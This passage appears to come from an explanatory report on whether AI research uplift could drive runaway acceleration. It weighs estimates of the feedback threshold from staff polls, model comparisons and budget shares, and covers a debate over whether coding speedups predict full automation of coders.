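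Cunningham and colleagues assume that research effort and algorithmic efficiency both triple each year, which makes the return to research 1. They estimate $k$ at 6.5 from how the index rises with training compute, assuming that better algorithms have the same effect as more compute. The threshold for $\varepsilon$ is then 1/6.5, or about 15%. At the threshold, a 1% improvement in algorithms adds 0.065 points to the index. This raises research effort by 1%, which in time improves algorithms by another 1%. If $\varepsilon$ is smaller, each round of improvement is smaller than the one before.

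The estimate of $\varepsilon$ comes from comparing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. It assumes no productivity gain from the earlier model, because studies had not clearly found one, and a 4× gain from the later one, based on Anthropic's staff poll. This gives $\ln 4 / 16$, or about 9% per point. With feedback of that strength, a 1% improvement from outside the feedback loop would eventually grow to about 2.3% and then stop.

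| Assumed rise in research effort | Over how many points | Rise per point |
|---|---|---|
| 4× | 16 | 9% |
| 2× | 16 | 4% |
| 2× | the first 12 | 6% |
| 2× | the last 4 | 17% |
| 11.7× | 16 | 15%, the threshold |

In the table's two middle rows, uplift doubles over the first 12 points and doubles again over the last four, for a total of 4×. The average would still be 9%, but the feedback would now be above the threshold. An average over the whole period can therefore hide a recent rise, and Cunningham and colleagues think the effect probably is rising. They point out that going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2. But four points is only about three months of progress at the recent pace, and no existing study could measure a doubling of uplift over so short a period with any confidence.

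Another problem is that the poll asked staff to estimate their own productivity, while $\varepsilon$ refers to total research effort, which includes experimental compute. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that research effort usually rises by less than the uplift to labour. With Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55 for labour, the 4× uplift adds only 5% per point. Even the hypothetical doubling over the last four points would add less than 10% per point.

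If the gain from AI doubles every five months, as in Kokotajlo's trend, and the index rises 15 points a year, coding uplift grows by about 6% per index point today. That rate never exceeds 11%, however large the uplift becomes. With a 3.5-month doubling time the limit is 16%, just above the threshold, but that would be enough for runaway acceleration only if coding made up all research effort. The AI Futures Model can still produce runaway acceleration because it also allows AI to become better than people at choosing what to research.

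Cunningham and colleagues suggest estimating $\varepsilon$ from spending instead, by multiplying the share of the research budget that goes to running AI systems by a factor for how much an extra index point improves the systems' work. Older studies put this factor at 0.15 to 0.3, but it is uncertain because it combines results from two studies that used different tasks and models. If the factor is 0.3, laboratories would have to spend just over half of their research budgets on running AI to reach the threshold, and if it is 0.15, even the whole budget would not be enough. Cunningham and colleagues think the actual share is still low.

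The threshold depends on disputed numbers. Cunningham and colleagues cite one estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year. If research effort only triples each year, the return to research rises to 2.1 and the threshold falls to 7%, below the 9% from the staff poll. But the tenfold estimate is hard to combine with a $k$ of 6.5. With training compute growing four- to fivefold a year, as it has historically, the two imply that the index should rise about 25 points a year, but it has been rising about 15. Lowering $k$ to match the observed rise brings the threshold back to 12%. The threshold rises to 23% if algorithms still improve threefold a year but research effort now grows fivefold because laboratories run so many more agents.

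In a later note for METR, two of the researchers called the calibration "very loose" and a first draft, and said they could not rule out a substantial acceleration. Progress could still speed up now even if the result is below the threshold, because the condition assumes that the numbers of people and chips stay constant, while laboratories are adding more of both. An acceleration from a result above the threshold might not last, because AI may be able to improve only some of the algorithms a model depends on, and the others could then limit progress.

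### From faster coders to no coders

A reader of the AI Futures Project's update objected to using speedups of human coders to predict when a company could do without them. The reader argued that any multiplier times zero coders is zero, so the modellers need evidence of AI working independently and should give it much more weight than evidence of people working faster.

The reply was that the transition is continuous, and that AI has already begun taking over more of the coding and will keep doing so until it can handle all of it, so uplift indicates how close AI is to that point. The reader accepted that uplift and full automation were probably related, but saw a difference between an AI that builds a component a programmer has planned and one that plans the whole system for a manager. He suggested watching whether small companies can ship successful software with staff who have little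 coding experience. He later added that the error could be in either direction, since managers might start asking AI instead of employees long before programmers reach a 32× uplift.

Suppose two laboratories both have a coding uplift of 20×. At the first, agents finish 95% of the tasks alone and could do the rest, though badly. At the second, people still spend a twentieth of the time they used to on every task, deciding what to build and rejecting bad work. If both laboratories fired their engineers, the first might lose little, while the second might produce almost nothing usable. Only the first is close to having an automated coder, but a study comparing people with and without AI would show the same uplift at both.

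The reply therefore depends on whether the remaining human work keeps shrinking at the same rate. Kwa's curve approaches full automation but never reaches it. The AI Futures Model's curve has a default ceiling of 105%, so it eventually passes 100%. Kwa calls that number somewhat arbitrary, and the modellers defend it by arguing that people are unlikely to remain better at some important coding task forever. Neither choice comes from uplift data, which cover only the early part of the curve. Kwa told the modellers that the main uncertainty was whether future automation would be as easy as the early automation we can already observe.

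Observers outside these projects also disagree about this. At a workshop that CSET reported on in January 2026, some saw the growing use of AI in research as a sign that full automation was coming, while others saw it as the ordinary use of better tools. A laboratory could test this by repeating, for each new model, the comparison that Chan and colleagues propose between people without AI, people with AI, and AI alone. If the gap between AI alone and people with AI closes as uplift rises, the modellers' extrapolation becomes much more credible. If the gap stays open as uplift rises, 20× uplift could still be far from an automated coder.
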